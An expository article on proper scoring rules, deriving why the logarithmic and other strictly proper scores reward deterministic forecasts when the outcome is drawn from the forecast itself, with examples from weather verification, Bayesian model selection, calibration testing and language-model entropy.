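# Proper scoring rules and why the logarithmic score fails when the outcome is drawn from the forecast

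## Proper scoring rules and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast after the event. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain, the formula converts her forecast and the next day's weather into a number. This number can be used to pay forecasters, rank them, or train a computer model to maximise it. A scoring rule is called proper if the forecaster does best, on average, by reporting the probabilities she believes. The logarithmic score, one of the oldest and most widely used proper rules, is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

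This incentive for honesty requires that the forecast not affect the outcome, as is the case with ordinary weather forecasts. If the outcome is instead drawn at random from the forecast, the expected logarithmic score is highest for a forecaster who assigns probability 1 to a single outcome, whatever the facts. This happens because of one term in the expected score that is harmless in the usual setting.

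### Expected scores and propriety

Suppose that exactly one of a finite list of outcomes will occur. The forecaster's report r gives each outcome y a probability r(y). The outcome itself follows a distribution q. A scoring rule is a function S(r, y) that gives a number to the report once y has happened, and the expected score is the average of that number when y follows q:

S(r, q) = Σ q(y) S(r, y), with the sum running over all outcomes.

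Higher scores are better here. Many meteorologists count losses instead, which reverses every sign and changes nothing else.

A rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(r, q) for every q and every r, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when r = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), now the standard treatment, uses these definitions. To apply them, one must first choose q, then hold it fixed while comparing all possible reports against it.

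The distribution q has two readings, and the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include an exercise on each. If q is what the forecaster believes, propriety concerns honesty, because she cannot expect to gain by reporting any other probability. If q is the real frequency of the event, propriety concerns accuracy, because over a long run of similar days a forecaster whose probability matches the frequency will outscore one whose probability does not. Both readings assume that the forecaster cares about her average score. One who dislikes risk needs a payment adjusted to her attitude to money, but the adjustment is usually routine.

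Not every sensible-looking rule is proper. The most natural idea is to pay the forecaster the probability she gave to the outcome, so that a report of 0.7 earns 0.70 if it rains and 0.30 if it stays dry. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. If she reports r, this linear rule pays her on average

0.7 × r + 0.3 × (1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

An honest report of 0.7 earns her 0.58 on average, a report of 0.9 earns 0.66, and a report of 1 earns 0.70. Her average payment rises linearly with her report, so she does best by reporting 1. She would also report 1 if she believed the probability was 0.51, because a report of r would then earn her 0.49 + 0.02r on average. Scoring by the absolute error, the distance between the report and the 0 or 1 that occurred, has the same effect for a yes/no event. *Proper Scoring Rules* includes this result as an exercise.

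The linear rule has the same fault for continuous quantities, where the forecaster reports a density. Gneiting and Raftery consider a forecaster who believes that a quantity follows the standard normal distribution. Her honest report earns about 0.28 on average. If she instead spreads all her probability evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, she expects to earn about 0.38, even though she believes the quantity will probably fall outside that interval.

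Statisticians have used rules with this defect in practice. The "predictive model choice criterion" penalises a forecast by its squared error plus its stated variance. If the truth has mean μ and variance σ², and the forecast has mean m and variance v, the expected score is −(m − μ)² − σ² − v. This is highest when m = μ and v = 0, so the best report is a deterministic forecast that assigns probability 1 to the mean. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, an honest forecaster scores −18 on average, while one who reports the mean with certainty scores −9.

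A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. The zero-one score is 1 if the outcome that the forecaster called most probable occurs, and 0 otherwise. If the chance of rain is 0.7, every report above 0.5 scores 0.7 on average. Honestly reporting 0.7 therefore maximizes the forecaster's expected score, but so does reporting 0.51 or 1.

### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is S(r, y) = log r(y), with natural logarithms. A forecaster who reported a 0.7 probability of rain scores log 0.7 = −0.357 on a wet day and log 0.3 = −1.204 on a dry one. The best possible score is 0, which requires giving probability 1 to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave that outcome probability 0 scores minus infinity.

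Statisticians often use the logarithmic score under other names. Choosing a model's parameters to maximise its average logarithmic score on past data is called maximum likelihood estimation. The negative of the score is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. The logarithmic score also adds up over a sequence. The probability of two events in a row is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

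Two further quantities explain why the rule is proper. The entropy of q is

H(q) = −Σ q(y) log q(y),

where an outcome of probability 0 contributes nothing. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally probable. The KL divergence (for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler) measures how far the report is from the truth:

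KL(q‖r) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / r(y)].

According to the encyclopedia article *Information Theory*, Alan Turing and his assistant Irving John Good used this quantity in wartime code-breaking, and Kullback, another code-breaker, worked out its properties systematically in a 1959 book.

The expected logarithmic score splits into these two pieces. Start from the definition:

S(r, q) = Σ q(y) log r(y).

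Write r(y) as q(y) multiplied by r(y)/q(y), and use the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum:

S(r, q) = Σ q(y) log q(y) + Σ q(y) log [r(y) / q(y)].

The left-hand sum is −H(q). Turning the fraction in the other sum upside down changes its sign, which makes it −KL(q‖r). So

S(r, q) = −H(q) − KL(q‖r).

It remains to show that KL(q‖r) is never negative. Jensen's inequality says that, for a curve that bends downwards as the logarithm does, the average of the logarithms of some numbers is at most the logarithm of their average. Apply it to the ratios r(y)/q(y), weighted by q(y), over the outcomes that have q(y) > 0:

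−KL(q‖r) = Σ q(y) log [r(y) / q(y)] ≤ log Σ q(y) × [r(y) / q(y)] = log Σ r(y) ≤ log 1 = 0.

The last step holds because the probabilities r(y) in the sum add up to at most 1. KL is zero only if both inequalities are equalities. Since the logarithm is strictly concave, Jensen's inequality is an equality only if all the ratios are equal. The other equality requires the r(y) to add up to 1 over these outcomes, as the q(y) do, so every ratio is 1 and r = q. If the report gives probability 0 to an outcome that can happen, KL is infinite and the expected score is minus infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore strictly proper.

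With a 0.7 chance of rain, the honest forecaster earns on average

0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.611,

and a forecaster who reports 0.9 earns

0.7 × log 0.9 + 0.3 × log 0.1 = −0.765.

The difference of 0.154 is the KL divergence between the truth and the report. The exaggerator gains a little on each wet day (−0.105 instead of −0.357) and loses much more on each dry one (−2.303 instead of −1.204). Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who reports 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 loses only 0.116 on average.

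In this example, the honest forecaster's expected score of −0.611 consists entirely of the entropy term, −H(q). Her report does not affect the weather, so q is fixed and this term is the same for every report she might make. It therefore does not affect her incentives, and her report changes her expected score only through the KL divergence. If her report could alter q, the entropy term would affect her incentives too.

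Even with q fixed, the entropy term makes it hard to compare forecasters who work in different places. Where the chance of rain is 0.95, a forecaster who reports that probability scores −0.199 on average. One who reports 0.8 there averages −0.292, still much better than a forecaster elsewhere who correctly reports a chance of 0.7. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise great care in comparing scores across different sets of forecasts, because the scores reflect both predictability and skill.

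Meteorologists tried to remove the effect with skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, usually the historical frequency, as a fraction of the greatest possible improvement. This correction generally destroys propriety, even when the underlying rule is proper, because the reference forecast's score depends on the outcome, and dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. For example, suppose the historical frequency of rain is 0.3, and a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 receives a logarithmic skill score for a single forecast. She maximizes her expected score by reporting about 0.41. The incentive to misreport can shrink when one skill score covers many forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the quadratic rule, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts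 grows.

### Tangent lines below a curve

Strict propriety for the logarithmic score came from a fact about logarithms, but a picture made only of straight lines covers every proper rule. The picture has the true chance of rain, q, on the horizontal axis and the expected score on the vertical axis. For a fixed report r, the expected score is an average of the wet-day and dry-day scores, weighted by q and 1 − q, so it traces a straight line as q varies. The line's height is the dry-day score at the left end, where q = 0, and the wet-day score at the right end, where q = 1. Under the logarithmic score, the line for a report of 0.9 rises from −2.303 on the left to −0.105 on the right.

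Now draw the lines for all possible reports together. Propriety means that above each point q the highest line is the one for the report r = q. The upper edge of the bundle is therefore the curve

G(q) = S(q, q),

the expected score of a correct report, or honest-score function. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards, so G is convex, meaning that a straight segment joining two points of the curve never passes below it. The line for the report r touches this curve at q = r and never rises above it, which makes it a tangent. Writing g(r) for its slope gives

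S(r, q) = G(r) + g(r)·(q − r).

Where the curve has a corner, several lines can touch it from below without crossing it, and g(r) can be the slope of any of them. Such a slope is called a subgradient. With more than two outcomes, the tangent line becomes a flat surface, g(r) becomes a list of slopes with one entry per outcome, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the products.

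The converse also holds, so we can construct a proper rule from any convex function G by scoring each report r with a tangent to G at r. A tangent to a convex curve never lies above it, so G(q) ≥ G(r) + g(r)·(q − r). The left side is S(q, q) and the right side is S(r, q), so the rule is proper. If G is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, each tangent meets it at only one point and the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove the equivalence for very general sets of outcomes, provided that expected scores are finite, except that a wrong report may score minus infinity.

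For the logarithmic score and a yes/no event, the slope of G at r is log [r/(1 − r)]. At r = 0.9, the curve has height −0.325 and slope 2.197. The tangent at 0.9 therefore has height −0.325 − 0.2 × 2.197 = −0.765 at r = 0.7, which is the exaggerator's score above. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.611, so the vertical gap between curve and tangent is 0.154, the amount she lost. For a general proper rule, mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. *Proper scoring rules and Bregman divergence* (Ovcharov, 2018) surveys both subjects and develops them as a single concept.

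Because G bends upward, more information can also raise a forecaster's average score. Suppose that half of all days have a 0.9 chance of rain and half have a 0.5 chance. A forecaster who cannot tell them apart reports the overall frequency, 0.7, and averages −0.611. One who can tell them apart reports 0.9 or 0.5 as appropriate, averages −0.325 on the first kind of day and −0.693 on the second, and gets −0.509 overall. Her advantage of 0.102 is the height of a chord of G above the curve at 0.7, and it is always positive for a strictly convex G. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (Bröcker, 2018) breaks down the average score for forecasters who are neither perfect nor ignorant. It equals the score that the overall frequency would earn, plus the gain available from telling days apart, minus a loss for information missing from the reports and another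 for probabilities that do not match the observed frequencies.

Ordinary decisions produce such curves too. Suppose a client can take several actions, each of which brings a certain profit in each kind of weather. The client takes whichever action is best according to the report and gives the forecaster the resulting profit. Each action's expected profit is a straight line in the picture, G is the upper edge of those lines, and the payment is a proper scoring rule. If there are only a few actions, the rule is not strictly proper, because many different reports lead to the same action. The computer scientist John McCarthy came close to this construction in the 1950s. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled asking how to pay a weatherman so that he would both report his actual probabilities and carry out the experiments his client would have wanted. The answer amounted to selling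 the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

### The quadratic score and what sets the logarithm apart

The main rival of the logarithmic score is the quadratic score, also known as the Brier score. It takes the squared difference between the report and what happened, outcome by outcome, and adds up with a minus sign. Written out,

S(r, y) = 2r(y) − Σ r(i)² − 1, with the sum running over all outcomes i.

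Some authors leave out the −1, and for a yes/no event many count only one of the two equal squares, which halves the score. Neither choice affects what a forecaster should report. The honest-score functions of the two rules are

- logarithmic: G(r) = Σ r(i) log r(i), which is −H(r);
- quadratic: G(r) = Σ r(i)² − 1.

Under both the logarithmic and quadratic scores, the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the true distribution q. It is zero when one outcome is certain and lowest when all outcomes are equally probable. Reporting r instead of q lowers the expected score by KL(q‖r) under the logarithmic score and by the sum of the squared differences between q and r under the quadratic score. The table gives the expected scores of five reports when the chance of rain is 0.7.

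| Reported chance of rain | Linear | Zero-one | Quadratic | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.580 | 0.700 | −0.420 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.660 | 0.700 | −0.500 | −0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.696 | 0.700 | −0.588 | −1.389 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | −0.600 | −∞ |

The largest practical difference, shown in the bottom rows, is that the penalty for false certainty is bounded under the quadratic score but unbounded under the logarithmic score. A result by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps to explain this. It can be illustrated with a crowd of clients who can each pay for protection against rain. Each client has a threshold t, the price of protection divided by the damage it prevents, and buys protection if the reported chance of rain is above t. A forecaster's score for a yes/no event is, up to a constant for each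 outcome, minus the total that these clients lose by following her report instead of having perfect foresight. Different proper rules correspond to different crowds. The quadratic score has clients spread evenly over all thresholds. The logarithmic score has them in proportion to 1/[t(1 − t)], which is 4 at t = 0.5 and about 101 at t = 0.99, so it gives much more weight to clients who care about the difference between very probable and certain.

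The logarithmic score is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose two forecasters report (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for three possible outcomes, and the first outcome occurs. Both score log 0.6 = −0.511 under the logarithmic rule. The quadratic rule gives the first forecaster −0.32 and the second −0.24, because it also depends on how they divided the remaining probability. José Bernardo showed in 1979 that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local rule either ignores the report or is a positive multiple of the logarithm plus a term that depends only on the outcome. The linear rule is local too, so Bernardo's theorem also shows that it isn't proper. With only two outcomes, every rule is local, because the probability of one determines the probability of the other.

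Researchers disagree about whether scoring rules should be local. Bernardo thought that a scientist's final conclusions should be judged only by the probability they placed at the true value. Some atmospheric scientists prefer rules under which a forecast of 19 degrees scores better than a forecast of 5 when the thermometer shows 20.

For continuous quantities, logarithmic scores can be positive and have no upper limit, because densities can exceed 1. In a forecasting competition at a Southampton workshop in April 2005, the values to be predicted were in fact discrete, so the scoring rule encouraged entrants to place artificially high densities on exactly those values. Requiring forecasters to give probabilities for the possible values instead removes the problem.

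### From weather verification to a general theorem

Probability forecasts of the weather are older than any theory of how to grade them. Bröcker mentions evidence of such forecasts from as early as the 1790s, though weather services began issuing them only in the 1950s. Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau opened *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) by observing that verification had been controversial for more than half a century. He thought one of the great difficulties was agreeing on a scale of goodness, and he proposed the quadratic score. Two years later Good, Turing's former assistant, proposed the logarithmic score and set out the general idea of a fee that rewards honest forecasts. The word "proper" came later, apparently from Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy in 1968.

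McCarthy's 1956 paper, *Measures of the Value of Information*, connected proper scoring rules with convex functions. McCarthy later recalled that the mathematician Andrew Gleason had found an error affecting the case of only two kinds of weather, but by then McCarthy "had lost interest and never understood exactly what was at issue". In 1971 Leonard Savage gave the representation by tangents its familiar form, though he called his formula "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version for finite lists of outcomes, which follows from their simpler, more general theorem.

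This work assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in his 1956 paper, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They quote his fourth assumption: "We assume that neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where "principal" is their substitution and means the person who pays for the forecast. Most later work takes the assumption for granted, as both Boeken and colleagues and Oesterheld and colleagues observe. In the inequality S(q, q) ≥ S(r, q), it is the reason the outcome has the same distribution q on both sides. Likewise, −H(q) cancels from the comparison of two reports only because the weather is equally uncertain whichever report the forecaster makes.

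## When the outcome is drawn from the forecast itself

Suppose a machine replaces the weather. The forecaster enters a report r, the machine draws one outcome using the probabilities in r, and she receives the logarithm of the probability she gave that outcome. If she reports a 0.7 chance of rain, the machine draws rain with probability 0.7. The outcome is self-generated, so q = r whatever she reports.

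Substituting r for q in the expected logarithmic score gives

S(r, r) = −H(r) − KL(r‖r) = −H(r).

The true distribution now equals the report, so the KL divergence, the only term that gave the forecaster a reason to be honest, is zero whatever she reports. Her expected score is then minus the entropy of her forecast. She couldn't change the entropy term when her forecast had no effect on the weather, but now she chooses its value. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and positive otherwise, so she gets the highest possible expected score, 0, only with a deterministic forecast.

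The forecaster maximises the negative of the entropy, so she minimises entropy. Descriptions of this incentive as "entropy maximisation" have the sign reversed. Maximising entropy would mean reporting a 0.5 chance of rain, which is the worst report she could give the machine. The mistake is easy to make because writers on scoring rules use "entropy" with both signs. *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules* (2015) notes that the best expected reward is the negative entropy and then calls it "the entropy function". *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* works with losses, so its "generalized entropy" is the smallest achievable expected loss, which is −G in the notation used here. Entropy maximisation is also the name of a different, legitimate procedure, in which a statistician who knows only a few facts about a distribution adopts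 the most spread-out one that fits them.

The table compares the machine with real weather that has a 0.7 chance of rain.

| Reported chance of rain | Logarithmic score, real chance 0.7 | Logarithmic score, outcome drawn from the report | Quadratic score, outcome drawn from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.500 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | −0.611 | −0.420 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | −0.325 | −0.180 |
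| 0.99 | −1.389 | −0.056 | −0.020 |
| 1 | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

Moving her report from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.154 with real weather and raises it by 0.286 with the machine. Suppose she raises her report slightly above 0.7. She now scores a little more on wet days and a little less on dry ones, and because the rule is proper, the effects on her expected score cancel to a first approximation. But the machine also produces more wet days, and she scores log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 0.847 more on a wet day than on a dry one. Each percentage point added to the chance of rain therefore adds about 0.0085 to her expected score. The difference between a wet day and a dry day is 2.197 at 0.9, and it grows without limit as her report approaches 1. It is zero only at 0.5, where her expected score with the machine is lowest.

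Her attitude to risk does not matter, because a report of 1 scores 0 every time, and 0 is the highest score the rule gives for a yes/no event. A report of 0.9 scores −0.105 nine times in ten and −2.303 one time in ten. Her knowledge of meteorology does not matter either, because her expected score, −H(r), depends only on her report r. An expert and someone who knows nothing about the weather therefore have the same best reports.

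### More than two outcomes

With n possible outcomes, there are n deterministic forecasts, and all of them get the highest expected score, 0. The uniform forecast gets the lowest, −log n, which is −1.792 for the roll of a die. A forecast spread evenly over k of the outcomes scores −log k, so ruling out any half of those outcomes raises the forecaster's score by log 2 = 0.693.

If a report is uneven, moving a little probability from a less probable outcome to a more probable one always raises the expected score. A forecaster who keeps shifting probability to her initial favourite will end up certain of it, however small its initial lead. Certainty about any of the other n − 1 outcomes would have given her the same expected score.

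Logarithmic scores add up over a sequence, so the expected penalty for uncertain forecasts grows with each one. If the machine draws all thirty outcomes from the forecasts, thirty independent daily reports of 0.7 have a total expected score of −18.3, compared with 0 for thirty reports of 1.

For continuous quantities there is no best report at all. Suppose the forecaster reports a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Her score when the value y occurs is the logarithm of the density at y:

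log r(y) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − m)² / (2σ²).

If y comes from the real world, with mean m and variance s², then the average of this is

−½ log(2πσ²) − s² / (2σ²).

A narrower forecast raises the first part and lowers the other, and the two effects balance at σ = s, the honest report. If the machine draws y from the forecast, however, s equals σ, and the part that should penalise a forecast for being too narrow is −½ for every width. What is left is

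S(r, r) = −½ log(2πσ²) − ½ = −½ log(2πeσ²).

This is −1.42 for σ = 1, 0.88 for σ = 0.1 and 3.19 for σ = 0.01. Each tenfold narrowing adds 2.30, without limit, so a narrower forecast always has a higher expected score. The formula does not depend on the mean m, so she can centre the forecast anywhere without changing that score.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), another popular rule for continuous quantities, gives a much smaller reward for narrowing an already narrow forecast. Its loss is the average distance between the outcome and random draws from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. When the outcome is drawn from a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, this loss averages 0.564σ. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) contrasts the CRPS, whose penalty for extra spread grows in proportion to σ, with the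 logarithmic score, whose penalty grows only with the logarithm of σ. Going from σ = 0.01 to σ = 0.001 therefore improves the forecaster's average score by about 0.005 under the CRPS and 2.30 under the logarithmic score. The CRPS does have a best possible forecast, which puts all its probability on a single value and has a loss of 0.

### Why another proper rule does not help

The trouble comes from a term called entropy, and it affects every strictly proper rule on a finite list of outcomes, including rules with no logarithm. The last column of the table suggests this, and a short argument shows it.

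Take any report r that gives positive probability to at least two outcomes. Suppose the machine draws outcome i, so that the forecaster scores S(r, i). Let e_i be the deterministic forecast of i. Strict propriety holds for every q, including the q under which i is certain, and for that q the report e_i beats every other. So S(e_i, i) > S(r, i). This is true of every outcome that the machine could draw. Averaging over them with weights r(i) gives

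Σ r(i) S(e_i, i) > Σ r(i) S(r, i) = S(r, r).

The left side is an average of the scores that the deterministic forecasts would get from the machine. At least one of these scores must be as high as the average, so some deterministic forecast scores higher than r, and therefore only deterministic forecasts can be best.

In the tangent-line picture, a forecaster facing real weather has a fixed q and chooses among tangent lines with different heights at q. When the machine draws the outcome from her forecast r, her expected score is S(r, r) = G(r), so changing r moves her along the curve G itself. For every strictly proper rule this curve is strictly convex, so its highest point is at one end or the other.

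In ordinary forecasting, the depth of the sag is the average gain in score from learning the outcome in advance. For an event that doesn't depend on the forecast and has probability 0.7, a forecaster who knew only the probability would average −0.611 under the logarithmic rule. One who knew the outcome would score 0 every time, a gain of 0.611 on average. A forecaster with the machine gets the same average gain by moving her report from 0.7 to 1, because this makes the outcome certain, although she has learned nothing.

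Whether a scoring rule is proper no longer matters. With real weather, the linear rule leads the forecaster to exaggerate, while the quadratic rule leads her to report what she believes. If the machine draws the outcome from her forecast r, her expected score is Σ r(i)² under the linear rule and Σ r(i)² − 1 under the quadratic rule. These differ only by a constant, so both rules give her the same incentive.

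A rule with a level G is easy to design and would make the machine pay the same for every report, but it would be useless for real weather. If G is level, its tangents are level too, except possibly at the two ends. The expected score G(r) + g(r)·(q − r) is then the same constant for every uncertain report and every q, so a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 0.7 loses nothing by reporting 0.2. Her expected loss from a false report is the gap between the curve and its tangent at that report, and there is a gap only where the curve bends away from the tangent. For a small error d on a yes/no event, the loss is about ½G″(r)d², where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. The same bending lifts the ends of the curve above the middle. A designer can't keep the penalty for false reports and remove the raised ends by adjusting the rest of the rule, because, as *Proper scoring rules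 for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains, a smooth G determines its scoring rule completely.

### Which certainty wins

Convexity alone does not determine which deterministic forecast is best. For a yes/no event, a rule is symmetric if G(r) = G(1 − r), so that swapping the names of the two outcomes changes nothing. The logarithmic and quadratic rules are both symmetric. Under a symmetric rule, G is lowest at 0.5 and rises on both sides, so a report with less entropy always beats one with more. For example, 0.9 beats 0.8, 0.8 beats 0.3, and reports of 0 and 1 tie.

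An asymmetric rule can break this pattern. The function G(r) = r² is strictly convex, so it gives a strictly proper rule. Its tangent at r gives a score of 2r − r² if it rains and −r² if it stays dry. Since 2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)², the score is negative squared error plus a bonus of one point whenever it rains. A forecaster who cannot influence the weather cannot affect the bonus, so she still does best to report what she believes. With the machine, her average score is r², which is 1 for certain rain, 0.25 for even odds, and 0 for certain dry weather. Even odds, the report with the most entropy, therefore scores higher than certain dry weather, which has none. The rule built from G(r) = (1 − r)² reverses this order, so certain dry weather scores highest.

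A proper scoring rule stays proper if we add a payment that depends only on the outcome. This payment doesn't affect incentives in ordinary forecasting, but when the outcome is drawn from the forecast, it rewards the forecaster for bringing about a particular outcome. For example, if we add a bonus c(i) for each outcome i to the logarithmic score, forecasting i with certainty earns exactly c(i), and the expected score is highest when the forecast gives probability 1 to an outcome with the largest bonus.

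The machine makes every report correct, but in other settings perhaps only a few reports would be correct once made. Oesterheld and colleagues call these reports fixed points, and they show that strictly proper rules favour the extreme ones in these settings too. If a fixed point is a weighted average of other fixed points, at least one of those others has a higher expected score. The proof again uses only the strict convexity of G, and it works for any number of outcomes. For a yes/no event, the best fixed point is therefore always the one with the highest or lowest probability.

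In their example, a newspaper publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run depends on the forecast in such a way that exactly three forecasts would turn out correct: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the logarithmic score these earn −0.325, −0.673 and −0.325. The middle one loses, and the other two tie, although depositors are hardly indifferent between them. If the newspaper instead used the rule built from r², with r as the chance of a run, the three would earn 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the best of the correct forecasts would be the one that very probably ruins the bank. (When a forecast shifts the event only partly, the best report is often not a fixed point at all.)

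### A simulated outcome in place of a real one

A forecaster with the machine cannot make a false forecast. If she reports that rain is certain, the outcome will be rain. Her forecast is accurate, though one may object to her choosing the outcome.

The same formula arises when the real outcome is unavailable, because it lies in the future or costs too much to observe, and an evaluator simulates one from the forecast instead. Here the forecast can be badly wrong. The evaluator's calculation sets q = r, even though the real chance of rain is still 0.7. The third column of the table shows the evaluator's scores, and the second shows the expected scores on real days. A report of certain rain gets a perfect 0 from the evaluator, but its expected score on real days is minus infinity.

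Statisticians have run into this problem when choosing among models. They want the model with the highest expected score on future data, but they don't have that data, so they need a stand-in. Vehtari and Ojanen (2012), in *A survey of Bayesian predictive methods for model assessment, selection and comparison*, call an approach "self predictive" if it uses each candidate model's own predictions as the stand-in. They cite a version that Bernardo and Bermúdez described in 1985, in which a model's expected logarithmic score is the negative entropy of its predictions. This estimate has the advantage of fluctuating less than one based on a small sample of real data. But a candidate that predicts with zero variance will be selected, and Vehtari and Ojanen point out that the method has no built-in safeguard against a poor fit.

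The statistician can avoid this problem by building one reference model m that describes her beliefs as well as possible, then scoring every candidate r on outcomes drawn from m. The expected score is then −H(m) − KL(m‖r). The entropy H(m) is the same for all candidates, so it doesn't affect the comparison, just as with real weather. If the reference model is bad, the wrong candidates will still score better, but no candidate will be rewarded merely for being narrow.

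Other criteria mix the two approaches. One is the criterion that penalises a forecast by its squared error plus its stated variance, which has no honest optimum. The squared error comes from real data, while the variance is the squared error expected if the model were right. Alan Gelfand and Sujit Ghosh proposed a more general form in 1998, with a weight of k/(k + 1) on the squared error and 1 on the variance. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, note that at k = 0 only the variances remain, so the model with the narrowest predictions scores best. Raising k brings back the squared error, but this checks only the predicted mean, so understating the variance improves the score at every k.

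Even so, Gelfand and Ghosh reported that their results were not very sensitive to k, probably because the candidates were models fitted to data, which limits the variance they can predict. The danger is greater with flexible models. Vehtari and Ojanen warn that a flexible classifier can give probabilities very close to 1 and still look well calibrated, so they recommend checking a model against observations before trusting any score whose outcomes are drawn from the model itself.

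### Expected and realised scores

The quantity −H(r) can legitimately be used as the score a forecaster should expect on average if her forecast is right. Bröcker interprets the entropy of the historical frequency this way, as a measure of its ability "to forecast draws from itself". Comparing the expected score with the forecaster's score on real outcomes tests her confidence.

A forecaster who reports 0.9 when the chance of rain is 0.7 expects a score of −0.325 and gets −0.765 on average. The shortfall of 0.440 shows that she is overconfident. One who reports 0.7 when the chance is 0.9 expects −0.611 and gets −0.441 on average, which is better than she expected. The shortfall is g(r)·(r − q), the slope of the tangent line at r multiplied by the error in the report.

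The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this comparison to define overconfidence. An expert is overconfident over a series of events if her total expected score exceeds the total score she receives. If she reports 40% for every event and 40% of them happen, her logarithmic score averages −0.673 per event, as she expected. If only 20% happen, she averages −0.592, which is higher than she expected, so she is not overconfident under this definition, and her forecasts should have been further from 50%. If half happen, she averages −0.714, which is lower than she expected, so she is overconfident.

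The thesis proves that this definition agrees with the more familiar idea that an overconfident expert would have done better with less extreme forecasts. The agreement holds under mild conditions, which the logarithmic and quadratic rules meet, but each rule requires its own way of making forecasts less extreme. The quadratic rule requires averaging the report with the uniform distribution, while the logarithmic rule, for a yes/no event, requires shrinking the log odds toward zero. Halving the log odds turns a report of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) into 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). If the real chance is 0.7, this raises the overconfident forecaster's average score from −0.765 to −0.617.

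Knüppel, Krüger and Pohle (2022), in *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions*, use the comparison as a statistical test, which they call the entropy test. For each forecast they compute the realised score and the score expected under the forecast, simulating many outcomes from it if necessary. They then test whether the difference averages zero. In one illustration they drew 1,000 pairs of values from a joint normal distribution and scored a forecast with the right means and correlation but half the true variances. The realised scores were clearly lower than the expected ones. In theory the average shortfall is exactly 1, or ½ for each variable. If the forecast variances were twice the true ones instead, the realised scores would exceed the expected ones by ½ in total, on average.

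Passing the test does not prove that a forecast is right. A forecaster who reports 0.5 every day scores −0.693 every day, whatever happens, so her expected and realised scores always match. Periods of overconfidence can also offset periods of underconfidence, so Knüppel and colleagues suggest plotting the difference between expected and realised scores over time. They also propose a more powerful test, which ranks each realised score among scores simulated from the forecast. If the ranks cluster at both ends, the forecaster often scores much better or much worse than the forecasts imply.

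Researchers have applied the same check to language models, which produce text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a predicted distribution. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) observes that a perfectly calibrated model would be equally uncertain per word at the beginning and end of a long text, but the entropy of the models it examined rose as they wrote. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own text with their logarithmic loss on text by people. They tested four families of models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on encyclopedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems.

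Models that had only learned to predict text had too much entropy, and the excess grew with the length of the text. The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate, because a model that continues from its own slightly odd output is working from unfamiliar text and becomes even less certain. By the fitted trends, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the discrepancy by about a tenth on the two prose collections and by about half on code. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes probable words more probable, reduced the entropy but worsened the models' scores on human text. Further training to follow instructions had the same two effects, and it left the largest models with too little entropy, meaning that their expected scores were better than their actual scores on human text. The size of this effect varied between model families. Cao and colleagues could detect it only by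 comparison with human text, because the entropy of a model's own output is equally low whether or not its confidence is justified.

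## A leaper whose confidence fixes the chance of success

In 2013 the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case, which she called Leap, where a person's belief works like the machine. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to jump. If he jumps with degree of belief x that he will get across, his chance of getting across is x. Greaves asked which degrees of belief would be rational for Bob, considering only what he has reason to think true. His wish to survive is a practical reason for confidence, so it does not count.

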